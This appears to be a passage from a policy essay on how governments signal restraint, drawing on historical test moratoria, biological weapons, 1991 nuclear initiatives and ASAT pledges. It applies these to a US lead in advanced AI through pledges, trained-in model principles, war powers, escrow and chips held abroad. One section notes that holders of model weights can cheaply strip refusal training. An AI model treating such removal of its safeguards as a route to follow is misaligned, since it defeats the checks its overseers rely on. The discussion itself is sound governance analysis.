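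American intelligence analysts put more weight on military needs and the Berlin crisis. According to their estimate, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), Soviet leaders wanted new tests, most urgently for missile defense, and had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When the United States didn't, and the West stood firm over Berlin, Soviet leaders decided, probably in late July, to resume testing. By then they had been preparing the test site for many months in case they needed it.

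The analysts also thought that Moscow had planned for the outcry. It announced the tests two days before a conference of neutral states in Belgrade, probably to avoid defying a formal condemnation. It may also have expected frightened neutral governments to call for negotiations over Berlin. If so, Soviet leaders saw the public reaction as partly damaging and partly useful for putting pressure on the West.

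Protests followed but did not stop the Soviet tests. Time described a sit-down near the Soviet embassy in London, an angry cable from a group in Tokyo, and a Nigerian trade union leader who recalled Moscow's support for the campaign against French tests in the Sahara. In the terms of the earlier model, the gain from breaking the promise had grown more than the penalty. Khrushchev had also been in power when the Soviet Union stopped testing, so a change of government played no part.

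Kennedy resumed underground testing in mid-September but waited until the spring of 1962 to test in the atmosphere. The British government was very reluctant to resume. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from its military or atomic scientists. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet surprise led Kennedy to insist on inspections that would detect preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves, *Time* reported.

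In June 1963 Kennedy took another unilateral step, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, whose detection they had been arguing about for five years.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. In February 1970 he added toxins, poisons made by living things. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile and kept only defensive research. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the offensive program had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons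 Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s.

The destroyed stockpile was a sunk cost. But unlike burning money, destroying weapons affects the sender's later choices, because a government must rebuild them before it can break its promise. If rebuilding costs R, the penalty for breaking the promise is m and the gain from breaking it is g, the government keeps its word when

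m + R ≥ g

If g is 50, a government that has only made a pledge must face a penalty of 50. If it would also have to spend 30 on rebuilding, a penalty of 20 is enough. Rebuilding also takes time, so rivals may notice and respond before it is complete.

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for an action that makes breaking a promise extremely difficult or impossible. Nixon's decision fell short of that because American scientists still knew how to make the weapons, and defensive research kept some of their skills in use. Destroying weapons can reassure a rival only if the rival knows that it happened and that nothing remains hidden.

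In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its own program, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made civilian medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

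Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their program better. But a government that did believe Nixon could also have decided to expand its program, since it would then be the only superpower with such weapons. The Soviet program therefore doesn't show whether Soviet leaders disbelieved the American signal or believed it and saw an opportunity.

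Either way, the United States kept its promise without getting the same restraint in return. It did not restart its program even after it came to suspect Soviet cheating. This precedent is discouraging for a sender that mainly wants to calm a rival, because the United States had destroyed its weapons and at least some of the people it needed to convince still thought it was lying.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

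On the morning of 27 September 1991, Bush telephoned Gorbachev about nuclear cuts that he planned to announce that evening. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991), Gorbachev checked that the United States would act on its own and was only asking the Soviet Union to consider similar steps, which Bush confirmed. Gorbachev responded positively in principle, then asked what the offer left out. It did not cover nuclear testing, on which Bush was "reluctant", or the submarines that carried long-range missiles.

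The United States would eliminate all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove nuclear weapons from aircraft carriers and take its heavy bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with cuts of his own. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) calculated that these cuts would destroy or put into central storage almost 75 percent of the Soviet Union's tactical warheads, those meant for use on or near a battlefield. The figure would rise to 100 percent if the United States also accepted Gorbachev's further proposals for matching steps.

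The next day, officials from both countries met in Moscow. According to the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), the American delegation did not want to negotiate over each side's unilateral steps. It offered to report regularly on how and when the United States was eliminating its weapons, and expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Neither side would inspect the other's work. The main penalty for breaking the promise was that the other side could stop too. This penalty mattered more for stored warheads, which a government could return to its forces, than for destroyed ones.

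The Soviet delegation welcomed the cuts but was wary of a further American proposal to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads each. General Ladygin pointed out that the United States already had twice as many warheads on submarines as the Soviet Union and three times as many on bombers. Giving up the land-based missiles would turn rough equality in long-range warheads into a two-to-one American lead, and the Soviet Union would have to spend heavily to restore the balance. Even in an unusually friendly period, the Soviet side considered who would gain an advantage and was not reassured by an offer of restraint that would remove its main strength.

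American intelligence agencies had their own doubts about whether Gorbachev could carry out everything he had promised, and they expected the elimination of warheads to take at least several years. They thought he wanted to reassert himself as a credible negotiating partner and that his government was worried about nuclear security. Most of the warheads for Soviet artillery and short-range missiles outside Russia were in republics that might soon break away. The failed coup against Gorbachev in August had persuaded Bush that Soviet instability was a serious danger. Both leaders therefore had reason to want these weapons under tighter control, whatever they thought of each other's intentions.

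The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's pledges the following month. By the middle of 1992, all the tactical warheads in the other republics had gone to Russia. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete some of the promised cuts, but there were no inspections, so outsiders could not settle the question. Interest in the episode returned as treaties between the two countries weakened, and Sokov and Potter (2018) reassessed it in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

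### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth straight at a satellite. In November 2021 Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites in a test, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022).

The United States gave up very little with the pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and the Secure World Foundation, which works on the responsible use of space, said the pledge confirmed what had been implicit policy since then (SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2022) said the United States had not announced any plan since the Cold War to field a weapon built for this purpose. The country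 could also continue to develop one, because the pledge rules out only destructive tests. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* noted that the pledge still allows tests in which one satellite destroys another.

Rivals can easily check this promise because a destructive test leaves a cloud of debris. A breach would embarrass the United States in front of the countries that followed its example. It would also endanger American satellites, which is why the Defense Department strongly supported the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Because the United States has so little to gain from a test, a small penalty is enough to make it keep its word.

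In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. By the time the Secure World Foundation published its paper, 37 other countries had done so, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. The other three countries that had, Russia, China and India, had not made the commitment. Russia and China had voted against the resolution, and India had abstained.

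Russia and China had proposed a treaty on weapons in space. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States opposed it without offering an alternative, and later began working with its allies to define responsible behavior in space. A rival could therefore see the pledge as an attempt to shift the debate to terms that favored the United States.

In October 2026 the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* noted that the United States had still not destroyed another satellite with a missile, but that no American law prevented it from doing so. A month earlier the United States had acknowledged operating weapons in orbit. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) called this a landmark moment in the militarization of space. The United States has not broken its 2022 pledge, which does not cover orbital weapons, but that omission means the pledge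 offers little reassurance to a rival worried about American intentions in space.

### The value of what they gave up

A skeptic could object that states renounce only what they no longer want, and the satellite pledge fits this objection well. *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that a ban on tests that create debris would benefit every state active in space.

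The objection also applies to much of what Bush and Gorbachev gave up. Before Bush's announcement, a study by the American military's Joint Staff had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells. They were expensive and caused trouble, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete, according to NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. American intelligence thought Soviet leaders had probably come to a similar conclusion about tactical warheads in general. The 503 long-range missiles that Gorbachev said he was taking off alert included some that were already out of service, according to an American intelligence brief reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991).

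By Spence's reasoning, such gestures reveal little, because an aggressive government can scrap obsolete shells as cheaply as a restrained one.

But officials often disagree about what their country can do without. The Pentagon's policy staff, including Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the Joint Staff's recommendation on artillery shells. Nixon closed a biological weapons program that worked, but the loss was easier to accept because the United States could still threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

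The test moratorium is the clearest exception to the objection. Military leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted to resume testing, and in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still argued that only an energetic test program could give the United States superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology. The moratorium was also the only one of the four promises that a government openly abandoned. Four cases cannot establish a pattern, but the model would predict this result if the penalties were modest in every case and only the moratorium required governments to give up something they badly wanted.

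New governments undermined their predecessors' restraint less than the type shift problem might suggest. Kennedy continued Eisenhower's moratorium, later presidents upheld Nixon's decision, and Yeltsin accepted Gorbachev's pledges. But apart from Kennedy, these successors would have gained little by reversing course, whereas a government that inherited a decisive lead in AI could gain a great deal.

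Giving up something of little value can still be useful. Bush's offer drew a matching response within eight days and helped get warheads out of republics about to become independent. These benefits came from the cuts themselves, not from what they revealed about either leader.

None of the four senders was about to escape retaliation, and none of their rivals is known to have been considering a preventive war over the weapons in question. Kennedy's government did consider preventive action against China's nuclear program. Burr and Montford recount that his advisers discussed attacking its facilities, perhaps together with the Soviet Union, if China kept building a bomb after a test ban. Khrushchev did not respond to American hints about joint action and argued that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". China refused to join the test ban, exploded its first bomb in October 1964,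 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Neither superpower attacked, but China's promise can hardly explain their restraint before the test, since China made it only afterward.

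## How a government could tie its hands over advanced AI

No court, treaty or inspector backed China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A promise about advanced AI could begin the same way, but a government can also write restraint into its laws and procedures. Patell and Guest propose several such measures for the United States. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Each measure ties the government's hands only if someone would punish a breach, even after the government had gained its lead.

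| Measure | Cost of breaking it | Who would impose the cost | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public pledge to respect sovereignty** | Lost reputation | Voters and foreign governments | Claim that the rival cheated first |
| **No-first-strike policy** | Lost reputation | Voters, allies, perhaps officers | Revoke the policy |
| **Appointments** | Resignations and public criticism | The officials themselves | Replace them |
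| **Principles in AI systems** | Delay and possible exposure | Auditors and staff | Use a system without them |
| **Less secrecy about new weapons** | Conflict with Congress | The few legislators who know | Restore the secrecy |
| **Stronger war powers for Congress** | Legal and political conflict | Congress and voters | Strike quickly or covertly |

### Pledges and appointments

The simplest measure is a public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States has made broader pledges of this kind in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A rival that doubts those pledges has little reason to believe a new one, but a breach would be easier to recognize if the pledge named AI.

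As with any promise of restraint, voters might forgive a breach, and other governments might be too weak to punish one. Even then, the United States would have one reason to keep its pledge, because breaking it would mean ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered by out-innovating its rivals. Patell and Guest think this would have some effect, but probably not enough to make the pledge credible.

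Regular diplomacy would help a little. New officials can repeat the pledge, which gives rivals some evidence that the policy has survived a change of government. Talks also help American diplomats find out whether rivals believe the pledge. If they don't, the United States can add a costlier signal while there is still time.

A no-first-strike policy would be more specific. Patell and Guest define a first strike as a nuclear or non-nuclear attack that aims to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A president could announce the policy in a national security memorandum or put it in the standing rules of engagement, which tell commanders when they may use force. Officers who ignored the rules would risk punishment, but a president who wanted to strike could change the rules first.

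Memoranda are just as easy to undo. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI and national security, which was less than two years old. He also promised to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A rival would have to weigh any American pledge of restraint against that aim.

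A president could also keep the policy but dispute what it covers. The United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear program as helping another country defend itself. Patell and Guest point out that a president could justify trampling a rival on the same grounds.

Appointments mainly give rivals evidence about the sender's type. An official with a long record of defending state sovereignty would damage their reputation somewhat by helping to violate it, and might resign or speak out. But the president can replace such officials, and foreign governments may know little about their records. Patell and Guest think appointments might matter most in the posts that oversee the most secret weapons programs.

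### Principles inside the AI systems

AI developers write model specifications, which describe how they intend their models to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a principle of respect for sovereignty to these specifications and training models to follow it. A model would then refuse to help with an attack on another country's survival.

If this worked perfectly, nobody would have to punish the government, because its own systems would refuse to help it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would need to know that nobody had done this, and that the United States had no secret model without the principles.

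Even a model that followed the principles might do general research that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor that ignored them. Developers could try to make every generation pass the principles on to the next. But they also want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a method for making good principles permanent could also make bad ones permanent. Special hardware might instead prevent models from having the most threatening capabilities, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could take several years to develop.

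A more modest approach makes the principles harder to remove. The government could require a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and strict limits on who may use the altered model. Breaking the promise would then take longer and involve more people, any of whom might object or leak the plan. Patell and Guest describe the resulting costs as minor but not zero.

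In 2026, American policy moved in the opposite direction. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. Trump's June memorandum directed agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

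A rival therefore has little reason to be reassured by limits that a private developer sets. The government could still write a sovereignty principle into its own systems, but it could also delete that principle later.

### Secret weapons

Rivals are likely to worry most about weapons they can't see. The United States protects its most sensitive military technology through special access programs. For some of these, the defense secretary can leave information out of the usual reports and tell only a few people on the congressional defense and intelligence committees: the chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff director and a security manager.

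Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons that AI helped create. The Defense Department could do so in its own policy, which a later secretary could reverse, or Congress could change the law. Patell and Guest also suggest that the department declare it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They further suggest that the under secretary for policy, who helps oversee these programs, take part in talks with rivals.

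More legislators would then know about a new weapon and could object before anyone used it. But they could not tell the public about it, so voters might never hear of a breach. Rivals would have to trust that legislators were objecting in private.

New rules could also reveal that a new weapon is near. Patell and Guest raise this danger both for special access programs and for changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Their model helps show how a sincere signal could backfire. In the earlier example, where B is unsure how much an aggressive A would gain, B waits without any signal if it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50 percent. Suppose A now adopts rules that would cost it 10 to break, and B takes them as a sign that A is close to a breakthrough. If B raises its estimate to 60 percent, its expected loss from waiting becomes

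0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 100 = 21.6

B would lose only 20 by attacking, so it attacks. If A would lose 20 by breaking the rules, B's expected loss from waiting falls to 19.2, so B waits.

Patell and Guest expect the benefits of such rules to outweigh the risk, because the rules are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage and could just as well point to a lesser weapon. The risk is also smaller if a government adopts the rules long before it has anything to reveal.

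### War powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who does so must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally end the hostilities within 60 days. Administrations have avoided these limits by defining "war" and "hostilities" narrowly. Government lawyers argued in 2011 that American air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", and in 2018 that strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes on Iran did not need approval from Congress, though some members disagreed.

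Patell and Guest suggest a law that would make the president consult Congress before using force against another state. Legislators could then object in advance, and a president who went ahead anyway would probably suffer more political damage. A law that required Congress's approval would be a stronger signal but harder to pass. Bills to revise or replace the War Powers Resolution failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023.

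Such a law might not cover an attack with autonomous weapons, the kind that rivals fear most. The 2014 bill applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", or that the president expected to last that long. An autonomous attack might put no troops into combat and end within hours. A definition based on the harm to the target would cover it.

Covert action is another gap. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins, but the law has three exceptions:

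- In "extraordinary circumstances", the president can inform only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders and senior intelligence committee members.
- After 180 days, the president can continue to withhold the information from the full committees by telling the Gang of Eight that such circumstances persist.
- The president can also give no advance notice and explain why "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently.

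Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a fixed deadline for late notice and abolishing the 180-day exception. The president could also be required to inform the armed services and foreign affairs committees of any covert operation that might amount to a use of force.

Even if the law had no gaps, Congress could punish a breach only afterwards. It could hold hearings, cut funding or impeach the president, but it might not want to punish someone who had just won lasting dominance for the country. The law would probably do more good before an attack, by giving officials who opposed the plan a legal reason to delay or refuse.

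### What became of earlier signals on military AI

The first case study in *Decoding Intentions* covers signals about military AI and autonomous weapons. CSET counts unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test AI models as ways of tying hands. It also warns that signals sent at the same time can contradict each other, which has become a problem for American policy.

The most detailed American commitment is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces it to 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves unexpectedly. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them.

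The directive requires less than many people think. It does not require a "human in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and it doesn't cover AI systems that help commanders choose targets. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such a system can shape a decision before a person formally makes it.

A government can also escape the directive by rewriting it. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue an update, and ordered annual reviews. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement about what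 "autonomous weapons" means.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a turn toward caution, partly because it calls for rigorous testing. Nguyen and Horowitz, however, observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Rivals would therefore have to trust the Pentagon to police itself.

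The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots, and wants it operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the officials in charge plan to ask Congress for new powers. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It is harder for a rival to rely on Congress as a check when officials expect to work around it.

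A law would bind the government more firmly than a directive, because a president could not repeal it alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the human-judgment rule and the weapons review process into law. The bill would also require a way for operators to stop each system and make the Pentagon track failures and near misses. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the responsible testing office by two-thirds. Congress was still working on the annual defense bill in early December.

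The Senate draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections or penalties. American guidance from October 2024 also prohibited taking humans out of the process for carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but Trump's memorandum rescinded that guidance and ordered a replacement. If the Senate provision becomes law, the American side of the Biden-Xi statement will have a firmer basis than it had in 2024.

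The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. Dozens of other states endorsed it over the next two years, but China and Russia did not. The declaration is not legally binding, so the main penalty the United States would face for ignoring it would be disapproval from the other endorsers, many of which are American allies and may be inclined to forgive it.

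All of these commitments concern human control and reliable weapons. They can reduce the danger of an accidental war, which is one of CSET's main concerns. But a government that planned to dominate its rivals would also want weapons that obey it, and a human commander can order a first strike. Rivals can therefore learn little from the commitments about whether the United States would use a decisive lead.

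### Should the United States rely on restraint?

One objection is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. The strategy makes sense if avoiding such a war matters more to the United States than being able to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Their reply is weaker if rivals would never attack, since the United States would limit its freedom without gaining any safety, though a government sincere about restraint would give up little.

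Supporters of restraint mean different things by it. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, from January 2026, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, partly because the United States has nuclear weapons, and they favor less punitive economic policies. Bringing troops home might reassure a rival more than a speech would. But they also want the United States to build up its AI industry under looser regulation, and they propose no limit on how the country could use a lead, so a rival that feared a decisive American advantage might still see a growing threat.

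Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, comes closer to proposing a promise of restraint. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Each country could disperse and protect its AI facilities and strengthen its cyber defenses to make sure it could survive an attack and retaliate, which would make it less dependent on its rival's promises.

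Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country absolute power. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja think the change could be much more sudden. They argue that once AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, one country could pull far ahead within months or years and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they maintain that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. For example, an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

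"Superintelligence Strategy" favors deterrence through threats of sabotage, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If a country seemed to be heading for dominance, its rivals would warn it and then disrupt its AI projects in increasingly serious ways. Talks and inspections would help each side understand what the other would not tolerate.

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for an attack and fears that nervous governments would start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. Mazarr recommends hiding and hardening AI facilities so that an attack would fail, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening could look like a drastic escalation, since it would leave rivals with fewer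 ways to stop a bid for dominance.

The distrust Hendrycks and Khoja describe is hardest to overcome when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive lead and that it wants to exploit that lead. Patell and Guest concede that their measures probably could not fully reassure such a rival. But they criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for not considering that a state could deliberately build trust. Doing so may be enough when the rival is less certain.

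Threats of sabotage don't remove the need for promises, because a country that stops its own project under such a threat must still believe that its rival won't race ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will eventually push states toward agreements they can verify and enforce.

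## Deposits, escrow and automatic penalties

To enforce an agreement, states need a penalty that still works after one of them has pulled far ahead. A deposit is one option, because the sender pays it before gaining a lead and gets it back only by keeping its word.

### Pricing a deposit

Suppose two AI companies promise each other to slow down, and each would gain 30 by secretly breaking the promise. Each places a deposit, D, with a bank, which returns it if the company keeps its word. Let q be the chance that a company that cheats gets caught and has to forfeit the deposit. Cheating then brings 30 − qD on average, while keeping the promise brings 0. The deposit deters cheating when

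D > 30/q

If cheating gains a rival 30, a deposit above 30 is enough to deter it when every cheater forfeits, but the deposit has to be more than 60 when only half of them do. In that second case, a cheater with a deposit of 40 would lose 20 on average and still come out 10 ahead.

The chance q is the chance that an inspector catches a cheater multiplied by the chance that the bank then keeps the deposit. If an inspector catches two-thirds of cheaters and the bank keeps the deposit in three-quarters of those cases, q is 50 percent. Better inspection or a firmer contract would raise q and so allow a smaller deposit.

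Mistaken penalties have the opposite effect. If a company that keeps its promise has a chance f of losing its deposit anyway, the condition becomes (q − f)D > 30. The table shows the amount the deposit has to exceed, first without mistakes and then with a 5 percent chance of one.

| Chance that a cheater forfeits | Deposit without mistakes | Deposit with a 5 percent chance of a mistake | Honest company's average loss from mistakes |
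|---|---|---|---|
| **100 percent** | 30 | About 32 | About 1.6 |
| **50 percent** | 60 | About 67 | About 3.3 |
| **10 percent** | 300 | 600 | 30 |

In the last row, an honest company loses as much on average as it could have gained by cheating. It would accept such a deal only if it valued the slowdown more than that expected loss.

The contract must also specify who receives a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the other company would compensate that company for having slowed down alone, but also give it a reason to make false accusations. Giving the money to charity would avoid creating that incentive.

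Neither company would want to lock up money unless the other did too. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) deal with a similar problem in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which examines a pledge by AI companies to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed it. Deposits could work the same way, with the bank returning the first company's money if the second doesn't pay.

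### Escrow for a country with a decisive lead

A company's deposit is fairly safe as long as a court can enforce the contract. No court could force a country with a decisive lead to do anything, so who holds the deposit matters much more. Patell and Guest propose an escrow into which the United States could deposit money, other assets or even computing power. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and they find it far from obvious that it should. They explore the idea for a future in which the danger of preventive war has become severe.

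It is unclear when the United States should get the deposit back. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a certain level, an aggressive government can wait for the money and attack the next day. Returning it gradually doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the government would gain 60 by exploiting its lead and has deposited 100, which the holder returns in ten equal yearly payments. After five payments only 50 is left, which is less than the government would gain by breaking its promise. But if the holder never returned anything, an honest government would lose the money too, and the deposit would be a sunk cost.

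One of Patell and Guest's answers is to return the deposit only a long time after the United States has reached a particular stage of AI development. This would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate a new international order or catch up. It is enough only if the American lead is temporary, because the promise expires when the deposit is returned.

The size of the deposit is just as hard to settle, because powerful AI could make today's sums look trivial. Patell and Guest mention that the United States could address this part of the power shift problem by adding to the deposit as its economy grew. A government that planned to break its promise could stop paying, but the missed payment would warn its rivals, perhaps while they could still respond.

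A country could also deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Even if it became ten times as rich, it couldn't produce a second original of its founding documents. But a scarce item makes a good deposit only if the people in power would mind losing it. A leader willing to threaten another country's survival might give up a few national treasures without much regret.

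Finally, a much stronger sender might take the deposit back by force. Bova and colleagues note the same weakness in the donation pledge, since a company that won the AI race might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Patell and Guest offer a partial answer: the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But a small country holding the deposit might hesitate to destroy the property of a government that had just overpowered a nuclear-armed state.

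### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States would keep many chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run its models. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

This removes the need for a return date, because the United States can use the chips all along. Suppose their future use is worth 100 to it, and keeping them abroad instead of at home costs an extra 5. It loses 5 if it keeps its promise and 105 if it breaks it, so the chips give it an incentive of 100 to keep it. A cash deposit of 100 could provide the same incentive, but nobody could use the money in the meantime.

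Losing the chips would deter the United States only if it still needed them after the breach. If it had enough chips at home, or if the chips abroad had already helped design the weapon it meant to use, it could accept the loss. The share held abroad would therefore have to be large. But a large share would also let the host pressure the United States by threatening to cut off access, even if the United States had kept its word. The host might also try to copy the models running on the chips. And because chips go out of date, the United States would have to keep sending new ones for the deposit to hold its value.

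### Iran's money in Qatar

Escrow depends heavily on who holds the money, as a recent dispute shows. In September 2023, about 6 billion dollars of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange between Iran and the United States. The Iran Primer's *Iran-US Prisoner Swap* reports that the money went into six accounts at two Qatari banks. Iran had no direct access to it and could spend it only on humanitarian goods such as food and medicine. Qatar and the US Treasury would oversee the purchases, and the State Department said at the time that the United States could freeze the money if necessary, according to Business Recorder.

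Iran let five American prisoners leave on 18 September. Less than a month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar agreed to refuse Iran's requests for the $6 billion from the prisoner deal. Iran had not yet spent any of it (Crowley and Rappeport, 2023, *U.S. and Qatar Deny Iran Access to $6 Billion From Prisoner Deal*).

Qatar said at the end of June 2026 that none of the money had reached Tehran and that its release was closely linked to talks between the two governments, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026). By then President Trump wanted Iran to spend the money on American goods. American officials had also discussed using some of Iran's frozen assets to compensate Gulf states for damage from past conflicts. One official said Iran's frozen funds would remain available as long as Iran took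 part in negotiations, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The case shows that new conditions can appear after money has changed hands, though it is not a test of escrow because Iran never offered this money as security for a promise. A depositor that expects new conditions has less reason to keep its word, because it may not get its money back even if it does. Qatar also describes itself as a mediator that carries out only what both sides agree, so a rival could block the return of an American deposit even if the United States had kept its promise. The contract would have to specify who decides whether the deposit is returned, and on what evidence.

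The case also suggests that a strong depositor might not need force to recover its assets. Iran had struggled to access its money in South Korea partly because countries holding Iranian funds feared American sanctions. If a bank that also feared those sanctions held an American deposit, Washington could threaten to impose them to get the deposit back.

### Penalties that trigger themselves

Patell and Guest also consider a penalty that doesn't rely on a third party's courage or independence. Under *automatic degradation*, some important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, would lock or gradually stop working if evidence emerged that the United States had carried out a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that would cut the power to crucial military data centers. They add that foreign hackers may already have such a switch, though not an automatic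 one. American agencies have reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

Patell and Guest compare this mechanism to an escrow in which a machine holds the assets, but its cost is closer to a tied-hands cost because the sender gives up nothing in advance. Its advantage over an ordinary political penalty is that voters and allies don't have to punish anyone afterward.

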